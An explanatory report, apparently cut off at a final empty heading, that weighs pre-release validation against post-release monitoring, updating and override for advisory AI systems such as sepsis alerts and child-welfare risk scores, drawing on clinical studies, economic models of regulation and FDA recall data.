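# Advisory AI Systems: Validation Before Release Versus Monitoring, Updating and Override Afterwards

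## Advisory AI systems and the safeguards before and after release

An advisory AI system is software that informs a person's decision. Its output may be a risk score, an alert or a written answer, and the person can follow this advice or override it by rejecting or departing from it. Hospitals use such systems to flag patients who may be deteriorating, and child-welfare agencies use them when sorting reports of abuse. People also ask general chat assistants health questions.

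Pre-deployment validation covers all testing done before an advisory AI system's output influences a real decision. Once the system is in use, its operators can monitor, update or withdraw it, and its users can override it case by case. Both kinds of safeguard take money and staff time, so an organisation has to decide how to divide its effort between them.

### Three examples

Sepsis occurs when the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care and survival* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) describes COMPOSER, a model that recalculates patients' risk of sepsis every hour at two emergency departments in San Diego. When a score passes the threshold, the nurse who next opens the chart sees a warning with the main factors behind the score. The nurse responds that no infection is suspected, that treatment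 is already under way, or that they will notify a physician immediately. In the first five months, nurses said they would notify a physician in response to over half of the alerts.

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call screeners decide whether the county should investigate reports of child abuse or neglect. They see a score based on hundreds of data elements. *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019), from the county's Department of Human Services, explains that the score predicts whether the child will later enter foster care. Some referrals carry a flag that makes investigation the default, but staff don't have to follow it. The department's *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) reports that staff agreed with 61% of those flags between December 2016 and November 2018.

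Someone using a health chatbot describes symptoms, reads the reply and decides whether to see a doctor, often with no professional involved. The chatbot can also give different replies to the same question. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) give this variation as one reason why testing before release is not enough.

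A tester needs a label to score any of these systems. The label is a verified outcome or an expert judgement to compare with the output. The county's label is foster placement, which is not the same as maltreatment. The chatbot's replies are free text, so someone must first turn them into something countable, such as whether each reply advised urgent care.

### What the tests measure

Sensitivity is the share of people with a condition whom the system flags. Specificity is the share of people without it whom the system does not flag. Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are correct, and it depends on the prevalence of the condition as well as on sensitivity and specificity.

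Suppose a hospital runs an alert with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity on 10,000 patients. If 5% of them have the condition, the alert fires for 400 of the 500 who are sick and 950 of the 9,500 who are well, so about 30% of alerts are correct. If prevalence drops to 2% while the model and its sensitivity and specificity stay the same, the alert fires for 160 of the 200 who are sick and 980 of the 9,800 who are well, so about 14% of alerts are correct.

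| | 5% prevalence | 2% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the condition | 500 | 200 |
| True alerts | 400 | 160 |
| Missed cases | 100 | 40 |
| False alerts | 950 | 980 |
| Positive predictive value | about 30% | about 14% |

The general formula is

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)).

An alert multiplies the odds of disease by sensitivity / (1 − specificity), which here is 0.8 / 0.1 = 8. At 5% prevalence, the odds rise from 1:19 to 8:19, and at 2% they rise from 1:49 to 8:49. A nurse who used to find a sick patient in roughly one alert in three now finds one in about one in seven. The total number of alerts falls only from 1,350 to 1,140, so tracking that total would barely reveal the change.

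This happens with real systems. Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”*, the paper that introduced COMPOSER, reported a positive predictive value of 20.1% among emergency patients at the hospital system where they built the model and 13.4% at a second one. Sepsis was present in 4.7% of the hourly readings at the first and 2.7% at the second. Adjusting the first figure for prevalence alone gives about 12%, so rarer sepsis seems enough to explain the drop. (The calculation is rough: sensitivity was also lower at the second site, and specificity slightly higher.)

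Prevalence depends on which patients are counted. Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues (2020), in *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care*, found sepsis in 6.5% of adults who came to Duke University Hospital's emergency department. Among adults the hospital admitted through that department, the figure is over 20%, according to *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*. A predictive value is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which of these groups it describes.

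Two other measures evaluate the score itself, without an alert threshold. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen person with the condition scores higher than a randomly chosen person without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1.0 is perfect separation. COMPOSER's AUC was nearly the same in the two hospital systems (0.945 and 0.938), even though its predictive value was a third lower in one than in the other.

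A model is well calibrated if its predicted risks match observed frequencies. Of the patients with a predicted risk of 20%, for example, about 20% should turn out to have the condition. A model can rank patients well by risk and still be badly calibrated. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) cites EuroSCORE, which predicts death in hospital after heart surgery. Across 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011, observed mortality fell from 4.1% to 2.8% while the average predicted risk rose from 5.6% to 7.6%. The AUC, which measures ranking, showed no systematic decline, so checking it alone would not have revealed that the model had come to predict almost three times the observed mortality.

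### Three kinds of dataset shift

Dataset shift is a difference between the data developers used to build a model and the data it receives in use. It is a common cause of degradation, a fall in performance after release, but it can also be present on the day of release.

The drop from 5% to 2% in the worked example is a shift in outcome frequency. The example assumes that sick patients still look like the sick patients in the old data, and well patients like the well ones, so sensitivity and specificity stay the same. But calibration gets worse. For example, the model still predicts a 30% risk for a group of patients whose true risk has fallen with prevalence from 30% to about 14%.

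If the inputs shift, the 80% and 90% figures themselves can no longer hold. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that reads ultrasound images of infants' kidneys to predict which obstructions will need surgery. Its AUC was 0.90 on held-out data but 0.50 on new patients, where it flagged every kidney, giving 100% sensitivity and zero specificity. The main cause was a change in image format from JPEG to PNG. When the team saved the new images as JPEGs, the AUC rose to about 0.85 without retraining. The new patients were also younger and differed in which kidney was obstructed, but correcting for age and side hardly helped.

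The last kind is a shift in the relation between inputs and outcome. In the worked example, patients with the same readings might no longer develop the condition because treatment has improved. This probably happened to some extent with EuroSCORE, since anaesthesia, surgery and aftercare improved over the decade. Patients were also older on average and the mix of operations changed, so more than one kind of shift occurred.

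### One system from development to replacement

COMPOSER has an unusually full published history. Shashikumar and colleagues trained it on 80% of the intensive-care and emergency records from one hospital system, set the alert threshold to give 80% sensitivity on those records, and tested it on the remaining 20%. Testing a model on the population that supplied its development data is called internal validation, and it mainly shows whether the model has learned quirks of its training records.

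External validation measures how well a model performs on data from other places or periods. The team froze the model and ran it on later patients from the same hospitals, where the AUC for emergency patients was 0.940. They then ran it on more than 330,000 emergency patients from the second hospital system. Van Calster and colleagues regard any single validation as a snapshot, because patients, measurement procedures and care differ between sites and change over time. They recommend a local study before a model is used at any site, and say that hospitals should consider monitoring it afterwards. In recurring local validation, each site tests the model before release and repeatedly from then on.

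Before release, the developers also built in a check that stops COMPOSER from making predictions about unfamiliar cases. The system compares each new case with stored examples from its training data and labels the case "indeterminate" if it resembles none of them closely enough. The developers suggest that, after release, a hospital could treat a change in the rate of indeterminate cases as a signal to retune the model.

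The next step was a silent trial, in which a system runs on live cases while the people making decisions do not see its output. It tests the real data feed, which is how Kwong's group found the image fault before any clinician had relied on the model. It also lets a team choose a workable threshold. In San Diego, a panel of physicians reviewed COMPOSER's output in real time, and the developers adjusted the algorithm in response. At Duke, the team ran a different sepsis model silently for three months and settled on at most four high-risk alerts an hour, a load it judged one nurse could handle. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found that most published trials report AUC and similar figures, but far fewer check the outputs against what clinicians on the spot found to be true. A silent trial also cannot measure how users react to advice, because they do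 not receive any.

COMPOSER went live on 7 December 2022, which made it possible to measure whether patients did better. Boussina and colleagues compared 705 days before release with 145 days after and estimated that in-hospital mortality among sepsis patients was 1.9 percentage points lower than it would otherwise have been. Observed mortality fell by less, from 10.3% to 9.5%. The estimate is larger because it compares the 9.5% with a statistical forecast that mortality would have risen to 11.4% without the alert. The study had no comparison group from the same months, and only one of the two hospitals showed a significant change, so the result is encouraging but does not prove that the alert reduced deaths.

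Post-deployment monitoring means measuring a system's inputs, outputs, use or effects once it is in real use. In San Diego, a dashboard checks whether the median of each input stays within limits taken from the training data, and staff recalculate sensitivity and predictive value biweekly. The inputs are available immediately, but staff must wait for labels before they can calculate the performance figures. For chatbots and other generative systems, Rao and colleagues also include service reliability, how people interact with the system, security against attack and misuse, legal compliance and large-scale effects on people.

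Updating means recalibrating, retraining or replacing a released system. The San Diego team had a rule to retrain their system if its performance fell below set thresholds, but they had not needed to by the time of their 2024 paper. They call this rule a predetermined change control plan. Regulators use the term more narrowly, for a plan that is authorised together with the product and lists changes the maker may later make without a new application.

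The update that did come was meant to improve the model. From 1 May 2024, a large language model read the clinical notes of patients whose scores fell in an uncertain middle range. Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025), in *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system for early sepsis prediction*, report that the updated system had a predictive value of 58.2% over its first six weeks. The old model's was 25.1% on the same 754 emergency visits, and sensitivity was 70.8% for both. So work after release can improve a system as well as restore lost performance.

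Withdrawing a system is the least documented step. The scoping review *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found many calls for rules on retiring models but little direct evidence of how organisations do it. Project Milk Carton's *The Number that Knocks* (2026) describes one case, though it is a weak source, an advocacy newsletter that relies on press reports. It reports that Illinois shut down a child-welfare score in December 2017, after the score had rated more than 4,100 children as having at least a 90% probability of death or serious injury and had failed to mark as high-risk some children whose deaths made the news.

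### What "matters more" could mean

The question of which safeguard matters more has at least three readings, and they can have different answers for the same system.

On one reading, the question is which stage prevents more harm in total. This is hard to work out because the stages overlap. The silent trial of the kidney model kept a useless tool away from clinicians. But a model that flags every kidney would probably not have lasted long under even casual monitoring, so the trial prevented only the harm that would have occurred before somebody noticed the fault. For a subtler fault, such as EuroSCORE's slow drift, that interval might have been years.

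The comparison can also be about where more effort would help most. A hospital that has tested a model thoroughly on its own patients but has nobody watching it afterwards will likely gain more from basic monitoring than from another validation dataset. A hospital about to switch on a vendor's model without any local test will likely gain more from testing it first. On this reading, the answer depends on what an organisation already does, and it can change as soon as the organisation adds a safeguard it lacked.

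Some failures can be detected at only one stage. Tests before release cannot detect later changes in patients or treatments. Silent trials also miss automation bias, the tendency to follow a system's advice when it is wrong. Misuse may be discovered only when the public has access. It means use of a system to cause harm, or use for a purpose or by people it was not designed for.

Only validation before release can measure a system's performance without interference from its own advice. After release, people act on predictions and change the outcomes, a distortion known as treatment confounding. If an alert prompts early treatment and the patient stays well, the record shows a false alarm. Sepsis alerts can also affect whether a patient is labelled septic. The San Diego definition is based partly on a blood culture and several days of antibiotics, both of which an alert encourages staff to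 order. Sendak and colleagues warn that retraining a model on such records has to account for this feedback.

The available kinds of evidence differ in what they can show about these readings. Theoretical argument can establish that a stage cannot catch a certain failure, but not how often the failure occurs. Recall records and case reports prove that failures got through, but they usually lack the count of uses needed to calculate a rate. Audits measure accuracy at particular sites, but not what happened to the people concerned. Randomised trials can settle whether a system changed decisions or outcomes where it ran, but they are expensive, and an average result may not reveal which safeguard was responsible. Experiments on users show whether people catch bad advice under conditions the experimenter chose. Simulations can compare updating policies on past records, if one assumes that people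 would have behaved the same way under a different policy. Tests of monitoring methods show how quickly a method detects a known change and how often it raises a false alarm. Surveys record what organisations say they do. A direct test of the first reading would assign some sites extra validation and others extra monitoring, then count the harm at each.

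## Theoretical arguments for relying on one stage or the other

### The case for shifting weight to the period after release

People who want more effort spent after release argue from the limits of validation studies. Van Calster and colleagues regard any single validation as a snapshot and give examples of how much a model's performance can vary with place, measurement and time.

A model's accuracy can vary widely between places. Researchers tested one model for predicting deaths among COVID-19 patients on 24 groups of patients from 16 countries. Overall, 0.65 patients died for every death the model predicted. At a new site, that ratio could plausibly fall anywhere from 0.23 to 1.89, so a hospital about to adopt the model couldn't know whether it would overstate deaths there fourfold or understate them by almost half.

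Good test results can be misleading. A model that detected hip fractures in X-rays had an AUC of 0.78 on held-out images. The AUC fell to 0.67 when researchers compared patients with and without fractures who were matched on age, sex, body mass index, recent falls and pain, and to 0.52, close to guessing, when they also matched scanner type and the priority of the order. Much of the model's apparent skill seems to have come from how hospitals handle patients they already suspect of having a fracture. The model could therefore perform worse at a hospital with different scanners or practices.

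Testing at more sites would help with both of these problems, but it can't reveal future changes. Researchers built several models of kidney injury from 2003 admissions to US veterans' hospitals and tested them on admissions up to 2012. The models ranged from logistic regression to neural networks, and all overestimated the risk more as the years passed. A better algorithm would probably not have prevented this, because the patients and their treatment were changing.

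Van Calster and colleagues want more validation studies, but they object to treating one favourable result as proof that a model is valid. They also question whether journals should require an external validation in every paper about a new model, because authors may then report only the one setting where the model did well.

In *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation*, Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) argue that external validation has become the final test in practice, because hospitals and developers rarely carry out the studies of real use that ought to follow it. Researchers often choose test data because they are available, and vendors then sell the same model to hospitals very different from the test sites. Many medical models also rely on information about how a hospital delivers care, so Youssef and colleagues would want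 an explanation if a model that predicts readmissions worked equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai.

Under this proposal, each site first runs the model on its own past records. It then runs the model silently on live cases, compares the output with what happened to the patients, and adjusts the model using the new data. After the model goes live, the site repeats the test at intervals and retrains the model when necessary. Software companies already work this way and call the practice machine learning operations (MLOps).

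Despite its title, this proposal keeps a test before release, but moves it from the developer's datasets to the place of use and then repeats it. Each hospital would need usable records, labels and people who can analyse them. Youssef and colleagues don't estimate what that would cost or say how often to repeat the test. Treatment confounding also makes the later rounds harder to interpret than the first.

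The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) faced a related choice in April 2019, when it issued a draft framework for medical algorithms that change after approval. It had to decide whether makers could sell only the version it had reviewed (a "locked" algorithm) or also one that keeps learning (an "adaptive" algorithm). In *Algorithms on Regulatory Lockdown in Medicine*, Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2019) think this distinction misses the main risks. Locking an algorithm doesn't prevent dataset shift, whether in the inputs (covariate shift) or in their relation to the outcome (concept drift). The kidney-ultrasound model failed in its silent trial because of a new image format, and locking it would not have prevented this. Babic and colleagues add a third risk, model instability, and recommend that regulators monitor how systems work in different and changing environments.

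Locking an algorithm still has value despite the drift argument. As long as the algorithm stays the same, its old test results still describe the system in use, and anyone investigating a fall in performance can rule out a change in the software. In remarks republished by Technology Networks in *Keeping Algorithms on Lockdown*, Babic and colleagues also warn that subtle updates, which often go unrecognised, can cause large and costly mistakes.

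### The case for the gate

These arguments establish that testing before release is not enough, but they leave open whether monitoring will find faults in time. Monitoring a system's effects can reveal a fault only after the system has begun to affect people, and some of the resulting harm may be permanent.

Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2023), in *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, model a regulator deciding whether to block an activity that may turn out to be good or bad for society. The regulator learns which only if the activity goes ahead, and can then order the firm to undo it at some cost. They find that the regulator should block the activity in advance only if it expects the activity to do more harm than good and undoing it later would cost more than a certain threshold.

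An invented example shows why both conditions matter. Suppose a product has a 40% chance of being worth +1 a year to society and a 60% chance of being worth −1, so that on average it loses 0.2 a year. If the regulator allows it, the truth comes out after one year, with three years of possible use remaining. A good product then adds another 3. The regulator stops a bad one, at a cost of k. The expected value of allowing the product is

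−0.2 + (0.4 × 3) − 0.6k = 1 − 0.6k.

This is positive if k is below about 1.67. The regulator should therefore allow a product that it expects to be harmful, provided that it can stop it cheaply, because the first year's use provides valuable information. (If k were above 3, the regulator would do better to leave even a bad product on the market.)

The regulator should count the harm a risk score could do in its first year separately from k, which covers only the cost of stopping it. Switching off a risk score usually costs little, which seems to favour releasing and monitoring it, but nobody can reverse the harm to a patient who has died. If a bad product caused society a loss of 5 in that year instead of 1, the regulator should block it even if stopping it were free.

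A firm may also deliberately make its activity harder to undo, as Ottaviani and Wickelgren point out. Their example is Facebook integrating its platform with WhatsApp's, which would make a later break-up more difficult. A vendor could do something similar by building its score into every part of a hospital's record system.

In the model, the regulator can only block the activity or allow it, and learns nothing by blocking it. This fits advisory AI systems badly, because a hospital can learn a good deal from a silent trial without releasing the system.

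The case for validation before release is stronger when outcomes take a long time to appear. Staff in San Diego can recalculate the sepsis model's performance every two weeks because they soon learn which patients developed sepsis. If a model predicts which patients will develop cancer within five years, its users may wait years to learn whether the predictions were right. Checks on the inputs could find some faults sooner, but they would miss errors with other causes. Meanwhile the vendor may have sold the same model to many more hospitals, so one fault can affect many patients before the first hospital has enough outcomes to detect it.

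Makers may also have little reason to look for harm. *Regulation and responsible innovation* (Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus, 2026) models a firm that divides a fixed budget between making its product work and investigating whether it is harmful. The regulator can act only after launch. If someone has proved harm, the regulator can fine the firm or ban the product. Without proof, it can investigate and may be able to ban the product as a precaution.

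Figueroa and colleagues find that if lawmakers give the regulator the powers that lead to the best decisions after launch, the firm does not investigate. When the expected harm is modest, the regulator lets a product of unknown harm stay on the market, so finding harm would only get the firm fined. When the expected harm is large, the regulator bans products of unknown harm and imposes the maximum fine on products whose harm it knows, so the firm makes no profit whether it investigates or not. To get the firm to investigate, lawmakers have to accept some worse decisions after launch, for example by allowing precautionary bans on products with small expected harm.

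This result depends on the assumption that nobody can easily modify the product, as with asbestos or lead paint. The maker of an advisory AI system can often repair a known fault, so it has more to gain from looking for faults. It may still prefer not to look if the repair is expensive and customers are unlikely to notice the fault.

### Economic models of approval and correction

For decades, economists have studied the choice between acting before harm and acting after it, mostly without software in mind. A standard starting point is *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, working paper 1983, published 1984), which compares liability for the harm firms cause with a safety standard they must meet before they start.

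In Shavell's model, a firm spends x on care, and the chance of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises. An accident causes harm h, which differs between firms. Each firm knows its own h, but the regulator knows only how h is distributed. The best level of care for society minimises

x + p(x)h.

Under liability, the firm instead minimises

x + p(x) · q · min(h, y),

where q is the chance that victims sue and y is what the firm can afford to pay. If victims don't always sue, or if the harm exceeds the firm's assets, the firm takes too little care. A regulator avoids that problem by requiring care directly. But since it can't tell firms apart, it sets the level that is right for average harm, which is too strict for the safer firms and too lax for the more dangerous ones.

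In Shavell's numerical example, harm ranges from $10,000 to $100,000, and the best single standard requires firms to spend $86.12 on care. If firms have $80,000 in assets and victims sue 90% of the time, liability works better than the standard. If firms have $60,000 and victims sue half the time, the standard works better, because under liability even the most dangerous firm would spend only about $80 on care.

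Using both a standard and liability is often best. In the case with $80,000 and 90%, the regulator should lower the standard from $86.12 to $70, since the prospect of liability leads most firms to exceed it anyway. In the case with $60,000 and 50%, liability adds nothing and the full standard should stay. Strong correction after release therefore justifies a lower standard before release, but it justifies having no standard only if victims always sue and firms can always pay in full.

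Victims of bad advice from software probably sue less often than that, because a clinician made the final decision and a missed diagnosis looks much the same whether or not an algorithm contributed to it. Shavell notes that people may not sue over harms that are hard to trace, spread thinly over many victims or slow to appear. On that reasoning, his model supports fairly strict checks before release for many advisory AI systems.

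Liability is only a rough stand-in for monitoring, however. It changes what a firm does before an accident, but it doesn't find or repair anything. Its administrative costs also arise only when someone is harmed, which Shavell sees as an advantage, whereas a hospital has to pay for monitoring all the time.

*Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2022) adds learning. In its model, a product is either good or bad for society, and nobody knows which. Tests before launch give noisy evidence and cost money for as long as they continue. After launch, evidence keeps arriving at no direct cost, but a bad product harms people in the meantime.

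The best policy in the model sets three thresholds for the firm's confidence that the product is good. During testing, the firm should abandon the product if confidence falls to the lowest threshold and launch it if confidence rises to the highest. After launch, it should withdraw the product if confidence falls to the middle threshold. A product should therefore sometimes stay on the market with evidence too weak to have justified its launch. Before launch, a firm that is unsure can keep testing without exposing the public, but after launch the model allows it only to keep the product on the market or withdraw it permanently. A hospital can put a live system back into silent mode, so it has less reason to tolerate doubtful performance after release than the model suggests.

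Henry and colleagues then consider an unregulated firm, which they assume earns the same whether its product is good or bad because customers can't interpret the evidence. Such a firm launches the product immediately and never withdraws it.

The best remedy depends on how much a good product benefits people other than its maker. If it doesn't benefit them, making the firm pay for all the harm a bad product causes is enough. If the benefit is moderate, the best policy combines official approval, the power to order withdrawal and some liability. If the benefit is large, the government should drop liability and set approval and withdrawal standards below their ideal levels, because a firm that captures little of the benefit might otherwise abandon development.

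The threat of withdrawal can also lead a firm to test before launch. If confidence in the product is close to the level at which the regulator would withdraw it, a launch is worth almost nothing to the firm, so it tests first, however expensive the tests are. Figueroa and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion about later regulation, because in their model investigating harm takes resources away from making the product work, and a firm that finds harm may have to pay a fine. Which result applies to a software vendor probably depends on whether its tests also help to sell the product. A hospital that asks for evidence of accuracy gives the vendor a reason to test that neither model includes.

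More seriously for the present question, these models assume that a product never degrades, so later evidence only reveals what was true from the start. They therefore leave out the changes that worry Van Calster, Youssef and Babic, which are one of the main reasons for monitoring. Henry and colleagues also assume that all evidence is public, but a vendor or hospital may keep its monitoring results private.

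### Estimates from heart stents

These models can show whether a factor favours more or less testing, but they don't give the right amount for a real product. *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* (Grennan and Town, 2020) estimates that amount for coronary stents, the small tubes that hold open narrowed heart arteries. It uses monthly prices and quantities from hospitals in the United States and the European Union between 2004 and 2013. Both jurisdictions required evidence that a stent was safe, but the United States also required evidence that it was effective, which often meant a large randomised trial.

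European doctors therefore had more stents to choose from but less evidence about them. They had 39 stents on average, against 11 in the United States, and they received the stents sold in both markets ten months earlier. But only 20% of the stents sold solely in Europe had a published clinical trial, compared with 85% of FDA-approved stents. The published trials of the Europe-only stents were also smaller, averaging 280 patients against 1,313.

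The difference in rules let Grennan and Town observe what doctors learned from the extra trials. Some stents were already on sale in Europe while their makers tested them for the American market. European use of these stents became steadier over time and rose on average, as one would expect if doctors were learning from the trials. Use of stents not in American trials showed neither pattern.

Grennan and Town built a model in which doctors choose among stents of uncertain quality and regulators decide how much testing to require. Longer trials reduce the risk of using a poor stent, but they delay good ones and raise the cost of entering the market. The total benefit to consumers and makers was highest with trials at least 16–17 months longer than European rules required, which was statistically indistinguishable from American policy. More testing could have raised the total benefit in Europe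 by 3–7%.

Doctors learned almost nothing about the stents' quality from ordinary use in Europe, because nobody systematically collected data linking each stent to the patient's outcome. This suggests that releasing a product teaches people little unless someone records the outcomes. If learning after approval had been as informative as a trial and had cost nothing extra, the benefit would have risen by an estimated 15–18%. That is an extreme case, but it suggests that good monitoring could be worth more than a longer trial.

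The study's numbers don't apply to advisory AI. Both regions required proof of safety, so the study can't show what would happen if a regulator relaxed that requirement, and in an article for LSE Grennan and Town advise caution in extrapolating from stents to wider policy. A hospital can also test a model on last year's records without recruiting any patients, so that kind of validation should delay access much less than a stent trial. The general trade-off does apply, and the FDA raised it for AI in 2026 when it asked about accepting more uncertainty before release. The study's finding that trials should be longer when existing products are better, because patients lose less by waiting, may be useful there.

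### An illustrative calculation

A simple model can combine faults that are present at launch with faults that appear later. It is only an illustration, and all its numbers are invented. Expected harm is

(p(1 − v) + d) · h · T,

where p is the chance that the system has a fault at launch, v is the chance that validation catches it, d is the expected number of faults that appear later, h is the harm a fault does each week, and T is the number of weeks until someone detects and repairs it.

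Suppose that the probability of a fault at launch is p = 0.2, the probability of a fault arising later is d = 0.3, and a fault causes h = 2 units of harm per week until it is repaired. If validation catches 70% of launch faults and repair takes 10 weeks, expected harm is (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.3) × 2 × 10 = 7.2. Without validation, expected harm is 10. If the organisation keeps validation but takes 40 weeks to find and repair a fault, expected harm is 28.8.

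Now suppose that later faults are rare (d = 0.05) and that outcomes take 104 weeks to arrive, so monitoring outcomes can't reduce T below 104 weeks. Validation then cuts expected harm from 52 to about 23.

| | Later faults (d) | Weeks to repair (T) | Harm with validation | Harm without validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast detection | 0.3 | 10 | 7.2 | 10 |
| Slow detection | 0.3 | 40 | 28.8 | 40 |
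| Slow outcomes, few later faults | 0.05 | 104 | about 23 | 52 |

Validation removes a share pv / (p + d) of the harm, whatever the values of h and T. That share is 28% in the first two rows and 56% in the last. Even perfect validation would leave expected harm at 6 in the first row, because it does not prevent later faults. Halving the time to repair would cut expected harm to 3.6. But the amount of harm validation prevents grows with T, from 2.8 in the first row to 11.2 in the second, so an organisation that detects faults slowly has more to gain from testing before release.

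The jump to 28.8 does not show that monitoring matters more in general, because the comparison is between a complete loss of validation and a fourfold delay in repair, and there is no particular reason to treat those two changes as equal. A fair comparison would be between the amounts of validation and monitoring that the same money buys, but the model does not include costs. It also leaves out the harm to patients who go without a useful system while testing continues, which Grennan and Town try to measure.

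The estimate of harm prevented depends heavily on the assumption that all faults are alike. Validation prevents 2.8 units of harm in the first row because each fault it catches would otherwise have lasted 10 weeks. If it mostly catches glaring faults that staff would have noticed within a week, such as when the kidney model flagged every patient, it prevents only 0.28 units. If it catches faults that would have gone unnoticed for two years, it prevents about 29.

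Harm per week may not stay constant. If use of the system doubles every ten weeks, a fault that lasts 40 weeks does about 15 times as much harm as one that lasts 10, instead of four times as much. This strengthens the case for detecting faults quickly, but also for testing the system before it spreads or releasing it slowly. Users who override bad advice would reduce the weekly harm, though automation bias limits how far anyone can rely on them to do so.

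The two stages also affect each other in ways the formula leaves out. Validation provides the baseline against which staff later judge whether performance has fallen, so skipping it may lengthen T as well as set v to zero. A repair can introduce a new fault, so frequent updates could raise d. The maker also partly chooses p, because in the models of Shavell and of Henry and colleagues, firms decide how much care to take or how long to test according to what they expect to happen after launch. Device recalls may give some idea of how often faults get through, but a rate observed under one set of rules could therefore change under another.

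## Recall and adverse-event records of medical AI devices

The FDA publishes a list of the AI-enabled medical devices it has authorised, and separate databases of recalls and adverse-event reports. Researchers can link the three to see which devices were recalled or had adverse events reported after release, and how much testing their makers had reported beforehand. The list includes software that only reads images, as well as whole scanners and blood glucose meters that contain some AI. It leaves out systems that the FDA doesn't regulate as medical devices, such as child-welfare scores.

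Most of these devices reach the market through the 510(k) pathway, which requires the maker to show that a new device is substantially equivalent to an older one, called its predicate. The maker usually doesn't have to test the new device prospectively on patients. Of the 691 devices that Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025) examined in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, 668 took this route.

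A recalled device may stay on the market. The legal term "recall" covers any removal or correction of a product that violates the laws the FDA enforces, so a software fix can count (Chen, Teng and colleagues, 2025, *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls*). Firms normally start recalls themselves, and the FDA orders one only in rare cases.

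### Recalls and testing before release

Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched the 950 devices on the list to the recall database in November 2024. Sixty devices (6.3%) had at least one recall, for a total of 182 recalls. Of those recalls, 43.4% came within 12 months of clearance, about double the rate an earlier study found for all 510(k) devices.

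The age of the devices probably explains part of that difference. According to Li, He and colleagues' *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models* (2026), the list had fewer than 100 devices in 2018, so many of the 950 hadn't been on sale long enough to have a late recall. But the risk did fall with time. Lee and colleagues' survival estimates, which allow for different lengths of follow-up, imply that 3.4% of devices had a first recall within one year, 6.5% within three and 8.2% within five. The rate therefore fell from 3.4% in the first year to about 1.6% a year in the second and third, and 0.9% a year in the fourth and fifth.

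Lee and colleagues also recorded what clinical validation the FDA's public summary of each device reported: none, a test on existing data or a prospective trial. The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported validation (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjustment for type of company, medical specialty and whether clearance came before or after 2020. Recalled devices with no reported validation averaged 3.4 recalls, compared with 1.9 for those tested on existing data and 2.0 for those tested in a prospective trial.

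Tinglong Dai, who co-wrote the study, told MedTech Dive that one of the most important causes of the recalls is that clinical studies aren't required. The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it could not confirm the study's numbers. A device with no reported validation may still have been validated in a study that its public summary leaves out.

Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found a much weaker association. They followed 903 devices until August 2024, and 43 were recalled. Devices with missing information about a clinical study had a recall hazard (the rate of recall at any given time) 1.39 times that of devices with a study. The 95% credible interval ran from 0.84 to 3.52, which includes 1, the value for no effect. Ren and colleagues still count this as an association because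 they required only an 80% probability that the hazard was higher.

The two datasets agree more closely than these results suggest. In Ren and colleagues' raw counts, 13 of the 505 devices with a clinical study had a recall (2.6%), compared with 17 of the 218 without one (7.8%) and 13 of the 180 with missing information (7.2%). Those counts give odds ratios of about 3.2 and 2.9, close to Lee and colleagues' 2.8. Most of the difference between the two sets of results therefore seems to come from the statistical models.

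The two studies differ partly in the outcome they analysed. Lee and colleagues looked at whether a device had ever been recalled, and allowed for its age only by splitting clearances into two periods. Ren and colleagues modelled the time to a recall, which accounts more fully for how long each device had been on sale.

Their model also includes more than 30 other characteristics, such as whether the device combines software with hardware. About 12% of combined devices had a recall, compared with 2% of standalone software. If makers of scanners and other machines report clinical studies less often than software makers do, some of the association Lee and colleagues found comes from the hardware.

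The model also adjusts for characteristics that are harder to justify, including whether users or makers had already reported problems with the device. If poor testing lets a fault through, users may report it and the maker may then recall the device. Comparing only devices with similar problem reports therefore removes part of the effect of poor testing on recalls.

Finally, Ren and colleagues used a statistical prior that assumes most characteristics hardly matter and pulls weakly supported estimates towards no effect. This guards against false findings when there are many variables and few recalls, but it can also shrink a real effect. The effect of validation itself is probably smaller than Lee and colleagues' estimate and larger than Ren and colleagues'.

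Li and colleagues studied adverse-event reports instead of recalls. They used a large language model to extract information from the FDA's summaries, and it agreed with human readers 81% of the time on whether a summary mentioned clinical testing. In an analysis they call exploratory, devices with clinical testing had less than half the hazard of a first report that devices without it had. Reports on a device's predicate were a much stronger predictor. Devices whose predicates already had reports had about nine times the hazard of other devices. New devices may inherit faults from their predicates, or some makers may report more diligently than others.

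| | Lee and colleagues | Ren and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devices | 950 | 903 | 1,247 |
| Outcome | Any recall | Time to recall | Time to first adverse-event report |
| Comparison | No reported validation against some | Missing study information against a reported study | Clinical testing against none |
| Result (95% interval) | Odds ratio 2.8 (1.6–4.7) | Hazard ratio 1.39 (0.84–3.52) | Hazard ratio 0.43 (0.24–0.75) |

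### What was wrong with the devices

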